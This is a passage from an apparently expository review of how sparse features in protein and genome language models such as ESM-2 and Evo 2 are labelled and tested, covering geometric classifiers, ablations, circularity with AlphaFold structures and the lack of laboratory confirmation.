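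Setlur and colleagues extended this comparison to every group of layer 4 features that share an InterPro label, and report that 78% of them are geometrically distinguishable. Their criterion compares which of the 44 numbers each classifier relied on most. The criterion can overstate differences, because many of the numbers measure the same property over windows of different sizes, and two classifiers may rely on different versions of it by chance. It can also miss differences, since the classifiers for a sharp-bend feature and a straight-stretch feature might both rely on curvature. The overlap between firing sites is simpler and more convincing evidence.

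### Geometry in metagenomic proteins and ablation tests

Setlur and colleagues next applied their classifiers, without retraining, to 50,000 families of metagenomic proteins. In layer 4, 376 features (3.7%) had a median PR-AUC above 0.5 on the metagenomic proteins where they fired. Feature 8518, for example, fires in known proteins on two regions rich in beta strands joined by a turn. Its PR-AUC was 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six metagenomic families. For features like this one, the geometric description also holds outside the annotated proteins.

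They also report that 3,875 families (7.8%) have at least one layer 4 feature that passes this threshold. They count 757,802 sequences as annotated on that basis, about 196 per family, which assumes that what holds for a family holds for its members. A family needs only one passing feature out of thousands to be annotated, so the 376 features are a better guide to how much transfers.

To find out whether ESM-2 depends on such features, Setlur and colleagues reduced the activation of feature 373 in 11 steps, from no change to complete removal, in the 20 proteins that activate it most. The best predictor of this feature's activation is how far apart in the sequence residues that are close together in space are. The model's predicted contacts changed steadily with the size of the edit, but the direction of the change is unclear. According to the text, the model predicted fewer contacts between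 residues 13 to 48 positions apart, but according to the caption for the same result, contact probability rose with the strength of the ablation at 25 to 48 positions. In a larger test of 200 features and 947 proteins, many edits changed the expected geometric property more than edits to controls, which were features active about as often.

These experiments are causal tests, which most work on unlabelled features lacks. But the smallest ESM-2 predicts contacts, not full structures, so the experiments can only test descriptions that involve contacts. Testing a description based on the curvature or twist of the backbone would require a model that predicts full structures.

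### Circularity with predicted structures

Geometric labels don't depend on curators, but they still depend on the evidence that curators use. Setlur and colleagues took their structures from AlphaFold, which relies on alignments of much the same sequences that ESM-2 learned from. If both models rely on the same conserved pairs of residues, a feature in ESM-2 will tend to agree with AlphaFold's structure even where the structure is wrong. Structures from ESMFold would be a worse check, because ESMFold builds them from ESM-2's own activations.

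Setlur and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated the analysis on seven proteins with experimental structures. The average PR-AUC was 0.67 with AlphaFold's structures and 0.66 with the experimental ones, and no score differed by more than 0.031.

This is reassuring about errors in AlphaFold's structures, but only for proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. For five of the seven proteins, the two structures differ by less than 0.5 Å, so nearly identical scores are unsurprising. AlphaFold also learned from experimental structures, probably including some of these. The one protein with a large difference, 5.0 Å, had a low score with both structures (0.30 and 0.28), so it is weak evidence either way.

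Even with experimental structures, a feature that responds only to sequence could appear to respond to shape. Related proteins have similar shapes even when their sequences have diverged, so any feature that fires at a fixed position in one family will fire on the same local geometry each time. For example, if a feature responded only to the sequence around the catalytic aspartate of kinases, a classifier could still predict its firing from the shape of the catalytic loop, and its firing sites would align closely in structure. Setlur and colleagues reduced this effect by sampling at most one protein from each cluster at 30% sequence identity, but distant relatives can share a fold at well below 30% identity.

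To tell whether a feature represents a shape or a family's sequence pattern, a researcher would need to test it on proteins from unrelated families that share the shape, and on proteins that share the sequence pattern but have a different backbone shape. A shape feature should fire on the first group and a sequence feature on the second. The same check would strengthen the metagenomic matches that Silberg and colleagues report. Metagenomic structures are nearly all predictions, and Setlur and colleagues note that AlphaFold's confidence in them is lower.

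### Evidence that does not depend on today's records

Researchers can test an unlabelled feature without a database by changing its activation and observing the model's predictions. Simon and Zou did this with three features that activate on every third residue in collagen-like stretches, where glycine recurs at that spacing. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden residue three positions later, and raised the features' activation at the visible glycine only. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position as well. In a longer sequence, the effect continued over several repeats and grew weaker with distance. Three other features that activate on glycines in general changed the prediction only at the edited position. The experiment therefore distinguishes features for the repeat from features for glycine in general. It shows how the features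 affect the model's predictions, but doesn't test what the residues do in a cell.

Later database releases provide a test of whether an unnamed feature marks functional sites, as they do for the unrecorded sites of a named feature. The unnamed feature gives no particular label to look for, but if it marks functional sites, the residues where it fires should gain new experimental annotations more often than equally conserved residues in the same proteins where it does not fire.

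Mungall and Joachimiak used this design for structures. They tested general-purpose language models on 30 experimental structures released from August 2026 onwards. Of these, 12 remained after they removed duplicates and any protein with at least 30% identity to one in a structure released before June. They could not establish when the models' training data ended, which weakens any test by date. This is less of a problem for ESM-2, which learned from sequences alone and so cannot have been trained on a newly solved structure.

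Testing features against new structures is slowest for features that match rare patterns, which are also the most likely to be new. If a feature fires in one protein in 1,000, a set of 30 new structures has only about a 3% chance of containing an example, and finding ten examples would take roughly 10,000 structures.

Mutation scans are faster because the data already exist for many proteins. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* links the silencing of annotated features to loss of function, and the same calculation would work for unannotated features. Hou and colleagues developed a method that learns which features to keep in order to predict measured properties such as folding stability, so the description of a feature comes from an experiment rather than a curator. They then changed those features to design more stable proteins, but evaluated the designs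 only by computer.

If a mutational scan shows that mutations are harmful where a feature fires, the main alternative explanation is that those residues are conserved. A convincing test would compare them with equally conserved residues in the same protein where the feature does not fire. If mutations do more harm where it fires, the feature adds information that an alignment lacks.

A laboratory experiment designed for the feature could go further, because it can measure a specific activity. If an unlabelled feature fires on a surface residue in one branch of the protein kinases, for example, a biochemist could mutate that residue in several of these kinases, with an equally conserved surface residue as a control and the equivalent of D274N as an example of complete loss of activity. Measuring ATP binding, catalysis and binding to the target protein separately would show what the residue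 contributes. The prediction should be recorded before the experiment, and the residue should be one that a biologist would not have chosen from an alignment.

### Laboratory confirmation of unlabelled features

A search found no case from 2025 or 2026 in which a laboratory confirmed the meaning of an unlabelled feature from a protein or genome model. The search was not exhaustive, especially for Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, so such a case may exist. In August 2025, Gujral, who led one of the studies of ESM-2 features, told MIT News that at some point, when models are much more powerful, researchers could learn new biology by opening them up.

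The best-known feature of Evo 2, number 19746, responds to prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. It already has a label, and its independent test was computational. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, reports that the feature responded clearly to prophages in some genomes but gave a noisy signal in others. The feature's predictions had a Matthews correlation of 0.636 with the true labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature had looked like a general prophage detector, so good results in a few genomes are not enough to establish a feature's label.

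Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of microbial proteins as probable enzymes awaiting experiments. They chose them by searching Pfam domain names for words that suggest an enzyme, so the list depends on annotations, not on unlabelled features. Their features do seem useful where sequence search fails. For 62% of the 123 test enzymes with no BLAST match in the training set, the top five predictions included the correct class. But Hu and colleagues could score these predictions only because the enzymes' functions were already known.

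The laboratory experiments in Biohub's 2026 release tested its method for designing binders, not the meaning of any feature. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), 36% to 88% of the small designed proteins bound their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies.

The closest case to a test of an unlabelled feature is TMEM65, a human membrane protein linked to mitochondrial disease. In Benchling's *Behind the Model* interview, Sal Candido of Biohub says that the protein's place in the ESM Atlas, Biohub's map of proteins, revealed similarities to ion transporters. Experiments by other groups have identified TMEM65 as an exchanger that moves sodium and calcium ions across the mitochondrial membrane, but Candido does not mention a prediction that Biohub published before them. The clue was also a resemblance to proteins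 of known function, so the case supports using features to annotate a poorly understood protein. Testing an unlabelled feature would require predicting an unknown property from it and then measuring that property.
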